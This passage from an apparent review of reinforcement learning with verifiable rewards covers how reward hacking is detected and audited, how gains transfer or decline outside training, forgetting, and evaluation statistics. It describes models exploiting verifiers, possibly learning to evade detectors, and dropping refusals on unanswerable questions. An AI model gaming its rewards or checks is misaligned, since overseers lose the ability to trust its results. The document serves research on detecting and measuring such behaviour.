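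Wang, Joshi and colleagues tested TRACE on models trained with answers hidden in the prompts. They labeled a response as hacked if the model got the problem right when the hidden answer was correct and wrong when it was false. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of hacked responses that are flagged. A perfect detector scores 1. On mathematics problems, TRACE scored close to 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning scored about 0.7. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6, and a 32-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning scored below 0.1. But F1 depends on how common hacking is. If half of the responses were hacked, flagging everything would score 0.67, so a score of 0.6 isn't necessarily useful.

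Gradients can provide a different signal. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) compute the weight change that would make each response more likely, compress it into a short vector and sort the vectors into two clusters. As the proof implies, the clusters alone don't show which one contains the hacked responses, so someone has to read and label 16 examples from the middle of each. In the experiments, strong language models did this in place of a human expert.

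With those labels, the method reached F1 scores of around 0.8 on code and logic questions, compared with about 0.6 for TRACE. On mathematics, it worked from the earliest checkpoints, where TRACE reached at most 0.53. It became less accurate once more than 90 percent of responses were hacked, because the clustering tends to produce groups of similar size. The result on logic questions is less certain because a language model also supplied the correct labels there, and two language models may make the same mistakes.

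Such a detector can also help repair a model. Wang, Pham and colleagues stopped a mathematics run early, removed the responses flagged as hacked and fine-tuned the model on the rest. True accuracy rose from 30.5 to 37.1 percent. Removing responses at random raised it to 32.0 percent, and a model trained without hints reached 48.4 percent. But if a detector's score becomes part of the reward, the policy may learn to avoid detection while still exploiting the verifier. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect this to happen with TRACE, although they haven't tested it.

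### Human and model audits

The most direct outside check is for a person to read an answer the verifier accepted and decide whether it is right. Because people are slow, researchers often use a language model instead. The error rates vary widely between studies.

In EvilGenie, several judges were nearly perfect on the clearly stated problems. GPT-5 missed no known case and raised one false alarm. But there were only about a dozen known cases among 308 submissions, and people fully reviewed only the submissions that some detector had flagged, so a cheat that every detector missed would count as an honest answer. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) used 517 human-checked records of coding sessions covering 54 kinds of exploit. GPT-5.2 detected 45 percent of the exploits when it judged each session alone and 63 percent when it could compare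 sessions. Models had more trouble detecting exploits that depended on the meaning of the task than ones visible in the code's form.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites a judge that was right about malicious software patches only 55.4 percent of the time, and confirms exploits by running them instead. Using the same model as author and judge is also risky. In an exploratory test, Zhang found that two frontier models were poor at recognizing their own accepted errors.

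When errors are rare, even a good judge can flag more correct answers than errors. Suppose a judge catches 90 percent of the wrong answers that the verifier accepted and wrongly flags 5 percent of the correct ones. If 1 percent of 10,000 accepted answers are wrong, the judge flags 90 wrong answers and 495 correct ones, so about five in six flags are false. A person can check the flagged answers, but this won't find the 10 errors the judge missed.

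### How many answers to audit

An audit of randomly chosen answers can limit how large the hacked share could be, whatever form the exploits take. If a fraction q of accepted answers are wrong, the chance that n random ones are all correct is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest q that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

If an audit of 300 accepted answers finds no errors, we can say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 1 percent of accepted answers are wrong. This limit is 3/300, where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.00. If the audit finds one error, the limit rises to about 1.6 percent.

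This assumes the auditor never misses an error. If the auditor catches only a fraction s, the limit becomes roughly 3/(ns). The last column of the table uses 63 percent, the better of the two rates for GPT-5.2.

| Audits, all clean | Limit with a perfect auditor | Limit if the auditor catches 63% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
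| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The correction works only if the auditor has a similar chance of catching each error. If the auditor always misses a particular exploit, more audits by the same auditor will not reveal it.

The audited answers have to be a random sample of what the verifier accepted. Checking only the shortest answers, or only those flagged by TRACE, doesn't limit how many errors the rest could contain. The sample should also cover many problems, because 300 answers to ten problems carry much less information than 300 answers to 300 problems. An auditor can check suspicious answers more often, as long as every accepted answer has a known chance of selection. If the chance is one in two for flagged answers and one in twenty for the others, each error found counts as 2 in the first group and 20 in the second.

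A clean audit also applies only to the policy that produced the answers. In the run by Helff and colleagues, an audit at step 200 would probably have found little wrong, but by step 500 the gap was a third of the scale. Exploits can spread quickly once they meet the growth conditions described earlier, so audits have to continue throughout training. With ten independent audits at 95 percent confidence each, however, the chance that at least one limit is wrong can be as high as 40 percent. To be 95 percent confident in all ten, the limit for each audit must be about 5.3/n instead of 3/n, so a limit of 1 percent requires about 530 clean answers per audit.

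Large training projects already audit continuously. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes auditing the training environments before the run and checking rollouts throughout it. It reports 305 fixes in 114 collections of environments. Some public environments had leaked the answers, for example through a program's stored code history.

Audits can also be used to correct training. In the digit-replacement task, where ordinary GRPO ended with 2.2 percent of answers correct, Moya and colleagues audited a random quarter of the accepted answers. They used the errors they found to push each update away from similar errors, while trying not to change how fast the acceptance rate rose. The model finished with 95.2 percent of its answers correct, compared with 97.2 percent when they audited every accepted answer. A program could check every digit, so the audits required no human work and were never wrong. A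 quarter of all accepted answers would be far too many for human auditors to read, and the experiment doesn't show how well the correction would work with only a few hundred audited answers.

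## Does reasoning get worse outside the training tasks?

An audit can show that nearly all the answers a verifier accepted were right, but it covers only the tasks on which the model earned rewards. The model could still have become worse at something else. Whether it has is a question about D, true correctness on the tasks met in use, and those tasks can differ from the training problems in several ways. For a model trained on problems like 17 × 24, they might include:

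- reworded or renumbered problems, such as finding the cost of 18 tickets at 23 dollars each;
- harder problems, such as multiplying two six-digit numbers;
- new types of task, such as a logic puzzle;
- abilities that training never rewarded, such as answering in one sentence on request, or pointing out that a question lacks the information needed to answer it.

### What counts as a decline

Reasoning has declined on a task outside training only if the trained model does worse on it than the base model did. A wider shift gap can also appear when the model's gains carry over only in part. Checking for a decline requires the base model's score on the same task, which some of the published results lack.

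### Distance from the training problems

Chen, Zhang and colleagues, who ran the oracle comparison, also tested how far the gains extend beyond the training problems. They used a text encoder to convert 44,785 problems into vectors, so that problems with similar meanings were close together, and trained on the 2,000 problems nearest the center of one cluster. They then sorted the remaining problems into five equal bins by distance from the training set and drew 80 test problems from each. The table shows the change from the base model, in points.

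| Model | Nearest bin | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

They conclude that specializing in one kind of problem can harm performance on others. But each bin has 80 problems, so the larger model's loss of 2.50 points is two problems, and the smaller model's loss is three. If the larger model lost five problems and gained three, for instance, chance alone would split eight changes at least that unevenly 73 percent of the time. A loss in any one of the five bins is also enough to meet their criterion for a "performance inversion", and a model whose true accuracy hadn't changed would meet it about 97 percent of the time.

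The steady decline from bin to bin is better evidence, and it appears in both models. It suggests that gains shrink as problems become less like the training set, though distance may not be the reason. The published results give only the differences, so the base model might already solve most of the farthest problems, leaving little to gain. The subject may also change with distance. The paper says in one place that the collection comes from its four benchmarks, one of which is medical, and in another that it consists of mathematics problems. Training another model on 2,000 problems drawn from the whole collection would help test whether distance is the cause. If that model also gained nothing in the farthest bin, those problems would be hard to improve on even with training problems like them.

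### Rules that contradict what the model knows

In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote mathematics problems so that each must be solved using a false rule stated in the problem. One problem defines average speed as time divided by distance and asks for the speed of a car that travels 120 kilometers in 2 hours. Under that rule the answer is 1/60, but the trained model answered 60. The larger model scored 74.80 percent on ordinary problems and 41.20 percent on the rewritten ones, and the smaller model scored 64.20 and 36.00 percent.

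These drops are far too large to be noise, but we can't tell whether RLVR caused them, because Chen, Zhang and colleagues give no score for the base model on the rewritten problems in either the main results or the appendix on this test. If the base model had scored 70 percent on the ordinary problems and 36 percent on the rewritten ones, its drop would have been as large as the trained model's, and training would have improved both scores by about five points.

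A baseline from elsewhere in the paper isn't safe to use either. In another appendix, the untrained larger model scores 79.00 percent on what appears to be the same set of ordinary problems, 4.2 points above the trained model. But the trained model led by about five points on the full MATH test set, so the two evaluations of the ordinary problems presumably differed.

### Harder problems

The experiment with five difficulty levels does include the untrained model. Each copy was trained on one level of MATH and tested on the other four, which gives 20 comparisons for each model size. The 7-billion-parameter copies did worse than the untrained model in five of the 20, by at most 2 points, and scored 1.6 points higher on average across all 20. The copy trained on the easiest problems scored 52.0 percent on the hardest, the same as the untrained model, so its training did not transfer to those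 problems but did not lower its score on them.

The 3-billion-parameter copies also did worse in five of 20 comparisons. Four of these losses were on level 5, where all four copies trained on easier levels scored 0.5 to 3.5 points below the untrained model. But on the balanced test set, copies trained on those same levels beat the untrained model on level 5 by 10 to 25 points, though the weaknesses of that test set described earlier may well have inflated the gains. Together, the two results show no consistent sign of harm.

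Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, designed a task that shows both whether a model solves a harder problem and how it tries to. The prompt contains the code of a function on strings of digits and an output, and the model has to find several inputs that produce that output. One function replaces each digit with its absolute difference from the next digit, treating the first digit as the one after the last. If the output is 22 and the input digits are a and b, then |a − b| = 2, so 20, 31 and 42 all work. Writing down that equation cuts the 100 possible inputs to 16. Pang and Wang call this *derivation*. The alternative, *enumeration*, is to guess whole strings and check each one, so rejecting 00 leaves 99 candidates.

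They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 200 steps on 18 such functions, with outputs of four to six digits and two answers per problem. On six new functions with outputs of the same length, the model reached about 91 percent accuracy and used derivation in 85 percent of its responses. It still scored above 80 percent when the problem asked for three to six answers. But accuracy fell to 6 percent on functions whose output is longer or shorter than the input. The model used derivation in fewer than half of its responses on those functions, and also when outputs were longer than in training. In most failures, it kept trying digits until it ran out of tokens.

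This changed after adding an equal share of easier-looking puzzles, in which each output has only one possible input. The table shows averages over three runs on the length-changing functions.

| Training puzzles | Accuracy (%) | Responses using derivation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Several possible inputs | 5.3 | 48.3 |
| Half with one possible input | 21.7 | 93.3 |

The improvement also appeared with a different set of functions. Adding more functions of the original type did not produce it, so variety alone doesn't explain the improvement.

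Pang and Wang attribute most of the difference to the choice of strategy, but judging by their figures, it seems to account for less than half. The first model's derivations scored at most 11 percent (5.3/0.483), assuming all its enumerated answers were wrong. At that rate, it would have scored about 10 percent if it had used derivation as often as the second model. The other 11 or so points must come mainly from the second model carrying out derivations better, unless the problems on which the first model guessed were unusually easy to solve by derivation.

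Their explanation for how a reward on the final answer can teach a strategy is more persuasive. Let p(s) be the probability that the current policy will eventually succeed from a partial response s. The advantage of the next token is then

A = p(s after the token) − p(s before it)

A step that rules out many wrong answers raises p more than a step that rules out one. GRPO doesn't compute an advantage for each step, but with large groups its average update points in the same direction as one based on those advantages. Guessing rarely succeeds when a puzzle has only one solution, so the difference in average reward between guessing and ruling out wrong answers is larger.

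If this account is right, other changes that make guessing less effective should also encourage derivation. Cutting the response limit from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000 and adding constraints on the digits both had this effect. But more derivation didn't always improve accuracy. With three single-solution puzzles for every one of the original type, the model used derivation even more often than with equal numbers of each, but it was less accurate, partly because it made more calculation mistakes.

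The 6 percent score on the harder puzzles is evidence of failed transfer, but it may still be an improvement, because the study has no score for the untrained model on them. The result also comes from one model, which Pang and Wang chose because the task was neither too hard nor too easy for it. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 27.1 percent on the original puzzles after training, while Qwen3-4B reached 97.8 percent within 20 steps.

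They did compare the trained models with the untrained one on six mathematics benchmarks, a new type of task. The average score rose from 35.1 percent to 35.9 after training on the original puzzles and to 39.8 after training on the mixture. Most of the larger gain came from three small competition sets, on which the model solved nine more problems out of 100. The model trained on the original puzzles did worse than the untrained one on two benchmarks, by one problem on AIME 2025 and by 1.1 points on Minerva. Training on string puzzles evidently did little harm to performance in mathematics, but the evidence that it helped is weak.

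### New types of question

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, trained models on one type of question and tested them on others. Each problem describes ten variables that influence one another, gives all the probabilities, and asks for the probability distribution of one variable. An *association* query might ask how likely the grass is to be wet if we see that the sprinkler is on. An *intervention* query might ask how likely the grass is to be wet if someone turns the sprinkler on. A *counterfactual* query might ask how likely it is that the grass would have been wet if the sprinkler had been off, given what actually happened.

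The types of query need different calculations. For example, seeing the sprinkler on is evidence about the weather, but turning it on yourself is not. Training and test problems used different networks of variables, so even a test on the same type of query as in training involved new numbers and connections.

The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5 models. Where it gives two figures, each comes from a model trained on one of the other two query types.

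| Query tested | Parameters (billions) | Untrained | RLVR, same type | RLVR, other types | SFT, same type | SFT, other types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | 3 | 16.5 | 50.0 | 41.9 and 43.8 | 56.4 | 37.1 and 54.3 |
| | 7 | 51.0 | 90.4 | 86.3 and 87.5 | 58.2 | 60.1 and 60.7 |
| | 32 | 89.4 | 97.4 | 96.4 and 97.5 | 69.8 | 68.4 and 70.2 |
| Association | 3 | 7.2 | 26.3 | 20.9 and 24.3 | 36.0 | 15.7 and 25.7 |
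| | 7 | 18.6 | 57.4 | 39.7 and 40.9 | 40.4 | 24.0 and 34.7 |
| | 32 | 58.7 | 78.0 | 74.1 and 74.1 | 48.0 | 39.6 and 46.0 |

RLVR on one type of query improved the overall score on the other types at every model size. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on intervention queries improved its score on association queries just over half as much as training it on association queries did. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the improvement was about four-fifths as large.

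The smallest model also improved, but apparently in a different way. In one sample of 80 problems, the share of its responses that skipped the necessary summing of probabilities rose from 36 to 80 percent. After training on intervention queries, its accuracy rose from 24 to 90 percent on the easy ones but fell from 10.4 to 8.6 percent on medium ones. Lu and colleagues suggest that its attempts at proper calculation had failed so often that it learned during training to avoid them. RLVR made derivation errors less common in the 7-billion-parameter model, which was better at calculation before training. A model's initial skill may therefore matter more than its size itself.

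Much of RLVR's lead over SFT in the table reflects the benefit of reasoning before answering, because the SFT models learned to give the final answer without any reasoning. On intervention queries, the 32-billion-parameter model with neither kind of training scored 89.4 percent when it could reason, while the SFT model, which answered directly, scored 69.8 percent.

Counterfactual queries show how an ordinary test set can hide a failure. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 66.2 percent on all 8,000 counterfactual test queries. But in most of these, the observation and the intervention barely affect the answer, so a model can ignore them and still be right. Lu and colleagues removed such queries, which the table also leaves out, and the model scored 13.6 percent on the remaining 712. In the responses they read, no model attempted the standard method, which makes a second copy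 of the network to represent the hypothetical world. The model did learn something useful, since the same training raised its accuracy on intervention queries from 51.0 to 86.3 percent.

### Forgetting compared with supervised fine-tuning

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of abilities a model already had when it is trained on a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) give the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning causes less of it than SFT does. They trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, with either GRPO without a KL penalty or SFT on the same prompts. They then tested the copies on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. Among the best models for each method, the GRPO copies improved on the new task with almost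 no loss on these benchmarks, while the SFT copies that improved more on the new task also lost more on the benchmarks.

(Chu and colleagues had already put a related claim in the title of a 2025 paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. That claim concerns how well a model does on new variants of a task, and a model could generalize well in that sense while forgetting something unrelated.)

The amount of forgetting in these experiments depended on how far training moved the model's responses on the *new* task. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the distance as

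average over new-task prompts of KL(base model ‖ trained model)

A curve based on this distance explained 71 percent of the variance in forgetting among the language models. In a small image-recognition network, it explained 96 percent, compared with 34 to 58 percent for measures of how much the weights had changed.

They argue that reinforcement learning stays close to the base model because it learns from the model's own responses. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method 40 percent of the time and by another 10 percent of the time, and fails otherwise. The nearest policy that always succeeds keeps the same proportions, using the methods 80 and 20 percent of the time. Its KL divergence from the original is log 2, or 0.69 nats. SFT on demonstrations that use only the rarer method would give a divergence of log 10, or 2.30 nats. If the demonstrations used a method the model uses 1 percent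 of the time, the divergence would be 4.61 nats.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that an idealized form of policy-gradient training finds the nearest successful policy. Real training ends somewhat farther away because it favors common solutions over rare ones. Their proof uses the divergence in the opposite direction from the formula above, but in the image network both directions predicted forgetting about equally well.

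Two of the experiments suggest that the training data affects forgetting more than the algorithm does. A version of reinforcement learning that trained only on correct responses caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, so punishing wrong answers isn't essential to limiting forgetting. In the image network, SFT on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

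Work from 2026 mostly supports the importance of the data but casts doubt on whether distance fully explains forgetting. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and a deliberately harsh SFT run shifted the distribution of a model's responses almost equally, by 0.01098 and 0.01093. The SFT run kept about 83 percent of the model's earlier performance, while the reinforcement learning run lost only 0.2 points on average. But the reinforcement learning run was light, raising accuracy on GSM8K only from 44.8 to 47.2 percent, so there was less learning to cause forgetting.

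*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) likewise reports that the divergence in outputs doesn't fully predict forgetting. In its experiments, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct kept more of its internal circuits under reinforcement learning than under SFT, but learned a set of science questions more slowly.

Changing the training data can also greatly reduce forgetting in SFT. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces the forgetting to tokens where the model confidently predicts something different from the training text. Ignoring those tokens during training nearly eliminated the forgetting. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed some of the model's own outputs into later training. Learning a series of tasks without this replay lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores on earlier tasks by an average of 13.93 points. Replay reduced the drop to 2.29 points at a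 replay budget of 1 percent and 0.65 points at 10 percent.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows theoretically that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can harm performance on earlier tasks even when the demonstrations are correct. In the paper's simple classifier, SFT also learns the style of the demonstrations, which shifts the boundary between right and wrong answers on those tasks. Reinforcement learning avoids this under exact gradients and a symmetric starting point, because its reward does not depend on style.

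These results suggest that RLVR is safer than ordinary SFT for abilities unrelated to the reward. They don't show that RLVR is harmless, because SFT on text the model didn't generate is a low standard. Shenfeld and colleagues also used only a 3-billion-parameter model in their language-model experiments, and they note that the behavior of the largest models remains unknown.

### Refusals and instructions

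An ability is more obviously at risk when the reward discourages it. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at an answerable problem. Four are right, three are wrong, and one refuses to answer, saying that the problem doesn't give enough information. The four failures all get an advantage of −1, so GRPO discourages the refusal as much as a wrong answer. The verifier is correct to fail the refusal, since the problem has an answer. But if every training problem has one, refusing is never rewarded, and the model may learn to answer questions that have none. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) is named after this problem.

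If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer or a refusal gets 0, a guess with probability p of being right gets p on average, so even a wild guess is better than refusing. If wrong answers get −1 instead, the average reward for guessing is p − (1 − p), and guessing is better than refusing only when p is above one half. Training can also include unanswerable problems and reward the model for recognizing them.

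These calculations show which way training pushes a model, but not how much the model changes in practice. One could measure the change by removing a necessary fact from each of a set of solvable problems, then counting refusals on both versions before and after RLVR. Both counts are needed because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the unanswerable versions. The six benchmarks in *RL's Razor* don't include such a test, so its reassuring results are weak evidence about refusals.

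The evidence on instruction following is only slightly better. One of those six benchmarks, IFEval, tests it directly, but an average can hide a loss on one benchmark. If IFEval fell by 6 points and the other five stayed the same, the average would fall by only one point. The counterfactual problems also test whether a model follows a stated rule, but without a baseline they can't show whether RLVR made instruction following worse.

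The string puzzles are a small example of a habit carrying over from training. When three-quarters of the training puzzles asked for a single answer, the model gave fewer answers than requested in 11.7 percent of the harder cases that Pang and Wang examined. They had picked cases where their models disagreed, so the rate across all prompts may be lower.

### What separates transfer from decline?

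In these experiments, trained models rarely score clearly below the base model, and most of the drops amount to no more than a few test problems. Failed transfer is much more common. It seems to depend on what the model could do before training and on whether the training problems require a method that also works elsewhere. In the causal study, the 7-billion-parameter model could already calculate some answers properly, and practice on one type of query helped with the others. The 3-billion-parameter model mostly couldn't, and it found a shortcut that worked on easy queries. In the string puzzles, the model could solve the original training problems often enough without consistently deriving its answers, and it tended to stop deriving them on harder problems.

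A real decline seems most likely when training penalizes behavior that users need, such as refusals. The small drop in the smaller *Tulu 3* model's safety average may be a mild case, if part of the loss came from answering requests it should have declined. Rewarding correct mathematics does not directly penalize programming skill. If this explanation is right, someone planning a training run could list the behaviors that the verifier never rewards, such as refusing, asking a question or giving several answers, and test them before and after training. A broad benchmark average could miss a decline in these behaviors because it would mostly measure abilities that the reward does not penalize.

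## How large must a measured difference be before it counts?

Several of the gains and losses described so far amount to two or three test problems. Differences that small can come from the choice of test problems, luck in sampling the answers, or the random seed of the training run. Researchers usually judge such differences against the *standard error*, the typical distance between a measured score and the score an unlimited test would give.

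### The error in one score

Suppose a model answers each of n problems once and gets a fraction p of them right. The standard error of that accuracy is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

An accuracy of 40 percent on 30 problems has a standard error of √(0.40 × 0.60 / 30) = 0.089, or 8.9 points. For 72 percent on 500 problems, the standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 500) = 0.020, or 2.0 points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the first score is compatible with a true accuracy from 22 to 58 percent, and the second with a true accuracy from 68 to 76 percent.

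If two models are evaluated on separate tests, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). Two models that score around 40 percent on 30 problems must differ by about 25 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Two that score around 72 percent on 500 problems must differ by about 5.6 points. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) mentions a ranking based on 36 samples that changed when the test grew to 500.

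The formula assumes that the problems are independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the standard error on one reading test tripled after accounting for questions that shared a passage. The formula would also understate the standard error on a test set with ten versions of each problem that differ only in their numbers.

### Why more samples can't replace more problems

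Sampling each problem many times removes only part of the error. With K samples per problem, Miller's formula for the squared standard error is

SE² = (V + S/K) / n

Here V is the variance in the model's success rate across problems, and S is the average variance between samples on the same problem. A larger K shrinks only the second term, so the uncertainty about new problems remains, as in the analysis by Zhu and colleagues.

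*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that success rates across problems fit a particular beta distribution well. In that distribution, the variance between problems equals the average variance between samples on the same problem. For 30 problems with an average success rate of 40 percent, the standard error would then be 8.9 points with one sample per problem, 7.1 with four and 6.4 with 32, and more samples could not bring it below 6.3. Treating the 960 answers from 32 samples per problem as independent would give 1.6 points, about a quarter of the correct 6.4.

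In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much sampling makes scores vary by running nine models 20 times each on the same mathematics problems. They describe the spread as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. Independent sampling on 30 problems can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the largest figures are probably ranges between the highest and lowest scores. They recommend at least ten runs for small benchmarks. Changing the computer cluster alone moved one model's AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points.

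### Comparing models problem by problem

When two models are tested on the same problems, mostly the same ones are hard for both. A *paired comparison* computes the difference between the models' scores on each problem before averaging, so the difficulty they share cancels out.

Suppose model A solves 72 percent of 500 problems and model B solves 75 percent of the same problems. If we treat the two scores as independent, the 3-point difference has a standard error of 2.8 points and is weak evidence that B is better. But because both models answered the same problems, we can use the number on which they disagree to calculate the standard error. If they disagree on 35 problems, with B right on 25 and A right on 10, the standard error is about √35/500, or 1.2 points, and the difference is about 2.5 times its standard error. If they disagreed on 135 problems, the same difference would have a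 standard error of 2.3 points.

Pairing and repeated sampling work best together. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models scoring near 50 percent must differ by 11 points for the difference to count in an unpaired comparison with one sample per problem. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated samples lowers it to between 2 and 4. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, the error from the choice of problems was about a sixth of the error from sampling. Extra samples therefore help much more when comparing closely related models than when measuring one model's accuracy.

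Pairing doesn't make small tests adequate, though. Suppose difficulty is spread evenly and the two models' success rates have a correlation of 0.5. Miller's formula then requires about 730 problems to detect a 3-point difference four times in five, even with unlimited samples per problem. (Miller gives 969, but that example uses a variance of 1/9 where the stated assumptions give 1/12.)

### One training run is one draw

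A different random seed changes the order of the problems and the rollouts, so it produces a different model. Testing one trained model more thoroughly doesn't show how another run would have turned out. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes a web-browsing agent that beat its supervised baseline by 5.1 points in one GRPO run. Over six runs, it averaged 49.7 percent, against 49.1 percent for the baseline.

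*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant that gives rarer solutions more credit. At pass@1, the variant led by 1.0 point with the main experiment's seed but trailed by 0.1 and 0.5 points with the other two. At pass@256, it led with all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points. If the two methods were equally good, the variant would still lead with all three seeds one time in eight. The similar size of the leads makes chance a less likely explanation, so the evidence for wider coverage (pass@256) is much stronger than the evidence for higher accuracy (pass@1).

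The number of runs needed for each method depends on the standard deviation σ between runs and the difference δ one wants to detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it, a rough formula is

runs per method = 15.7 · σ²/δ²

The web agent's runs had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so detecting a 2-point improvement would take about 25 runs per method. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models on programming problems and found a standard deviation of at most about 1 point for a 7-billion-parameter model and about 0.5 or less for a 32-billion-parameter one. Four runs per method would be enough to detect the same improvement in the 7-billion-parameter model. Researchers can't know how much their own results vary without repeating at least a few runs.

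### Picking the best of many checkpoints

A training run usually produces many checkpoints, and the highest score among them is probably due in part to luck. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and each is tested once on AIME 2024, with random error that has a standard deviation of 4.8 points, the value Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for one small model. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 9 points too high on average.

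Papers often report the score of a run's best checkpoint. *Learning Beyond What You Sample* (2026) tests every model every five steps and reports the highest-scoring checkpoint. It applies this rule to all methods, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves all the scores too high. In the experiments of *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), picking each run's best checkpoint instead of one at a fixed amount of training added an average of 1.98 points for the baselines and 1.71 for the new method. Some of this gain may be real, because a model can get worse late in training.

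Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested whether careful checkpoint selection finds a better model. Across 75 fine-tuning runs, the best and worst checkpoints of a run typically differed by 3.5 points. But in 60 mathematics runs, choosing the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on about 300 validation examples beat keeping the last one by only 0.01 points on separate test problems (95 percent interval −0.33 to +0.35). Selection may help more in RLVR, where accuracy can collapse late in a run.

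The remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of problems and report its score on a second set that played no part in the choice. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), which trains agents that work in a computer terminal, chooses checkpoints on validation tasks and uses the benchmark only for the final report. *GCPO* (2026) avoids the choice by using the same training step for every method and seed on a given task, which works if nobody picked that step by looking at the test scores. If someone tries another checkpoint because of a disappointing result on the second set, that set has become part of the choice.

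### Baselines that were too low

An error in the base model's score affects the measured gain as much as an error in the trained model's. Chandak and colleagues examined seven widely discussed papers on reinforcement learning. In most of them, the base model's score was well below official or standardized results. In quite a few, the trained model scored below the properly tested base model.

Chandak and colleagues' comparison also has a weakness, because it takes the trained models' scores from the papers and the base models' scores from elsewhere. A better test setup might have raised both sets of scores. Settling this requires running both models through the same setup, so Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release the trained weights and individual answers.

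Hochlehnert and colleagues retested released models. Some had been trained with reinforcement learning from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning. Among these, they found robust gains only for DeepScaleR. Gains were more robust for models trained from Qwen base models. One such model, Oat-Zero, scored 79.4 percent on MATH-500, compared with 64.3 percent for its base model.

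They also conclude that reinforcement learning is prone to overfitting, because gains on AIME 2024 didn't carry over to AIME 2025. Their error bars support this for only some models. LIMR, trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 10.0 points on the 2024 problems and lost 0.9 on the 2025 ones. These changes differ by 10.9 points, with a standard error of about 2.3 from sampling. FastCuRL, trained from the distilled model, gained 7.6 and 4.7 points. Those gains differ by 2.9 points, with a standard error of 2.9, so they aren't evidence of overfitting. Even LIMR's result may not reflect overfitting during reinforcement learning, because each year has only 30 problems and Qwen may have seen the 2024 ones in pretraining.

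### Matching the budget

In the position paper *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that RLVR brings real progress but that published gains are often overstated. One reason is that the base model and the trained model are tested with different budgets. A fair comparison gives both models the same number of attempts, token limit and sampling settings. If a model solves every problem with probability 0.2 on each attempt, its pass@1 is 20 percent and its pass@5 is 67 percent. Comparing a trained model's pass@5 with a base model's pass@1 could therefore show a 47-point gain even if the two models were identical.

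Token limits can have a similar effect. In the paper's measurements on AIME 2024, the median response was 16,363 tokens long for R1-Distill-1.5B and 9,780 for DeepScaleR, which was trained from it. A 12,000-token limit would cut off more than half of the starting model's responses but fewer than half of the trained model's, which would exaggerate the benefit of training.

Tu and colleagues retested released models with 32 samples per problem, using the same prompts and verifier for every model. The table gives AIME 2024 results for three models trained from R1-Distill-1.5B. R1-Distill-1.5B itself scored 31.15 percent in their tests and 28.7 percent in tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues.

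| Model | Published score (%) | Score in Tu and colleagues (%) | Gain over starting model, Tu and colleagues | Gain over starting model, Hochlehnert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.70 | 30.94 | −0.2 | +1.0 |
| STILL-3 | 39.33 | 31.46 | +0.3 | +6.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.10 | 38.54 | +7.4 | +8.3 |

Both groups found no clear gain for Open-RS3 and a substantial gain for DeepScaleR. Their results for STILL-3 differ by nearly 6 points, although both groups averaged many samples.

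Of the 14 published scores that Tu and colleagues retested, eight fell and six rose. One Nemotron model lost 8.71 points on Minerva but gained 6.41 on AMC 2023, another competition set. Four of the changes on AIME were between 1 and 3 points, no more than the 3 to 5 points that the paper attributes to seeds and sampling settings alone. The retests changed several settings at once, so it's unclear how much of any drop came from the budget.

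### From "I don't know" to a wrong answer

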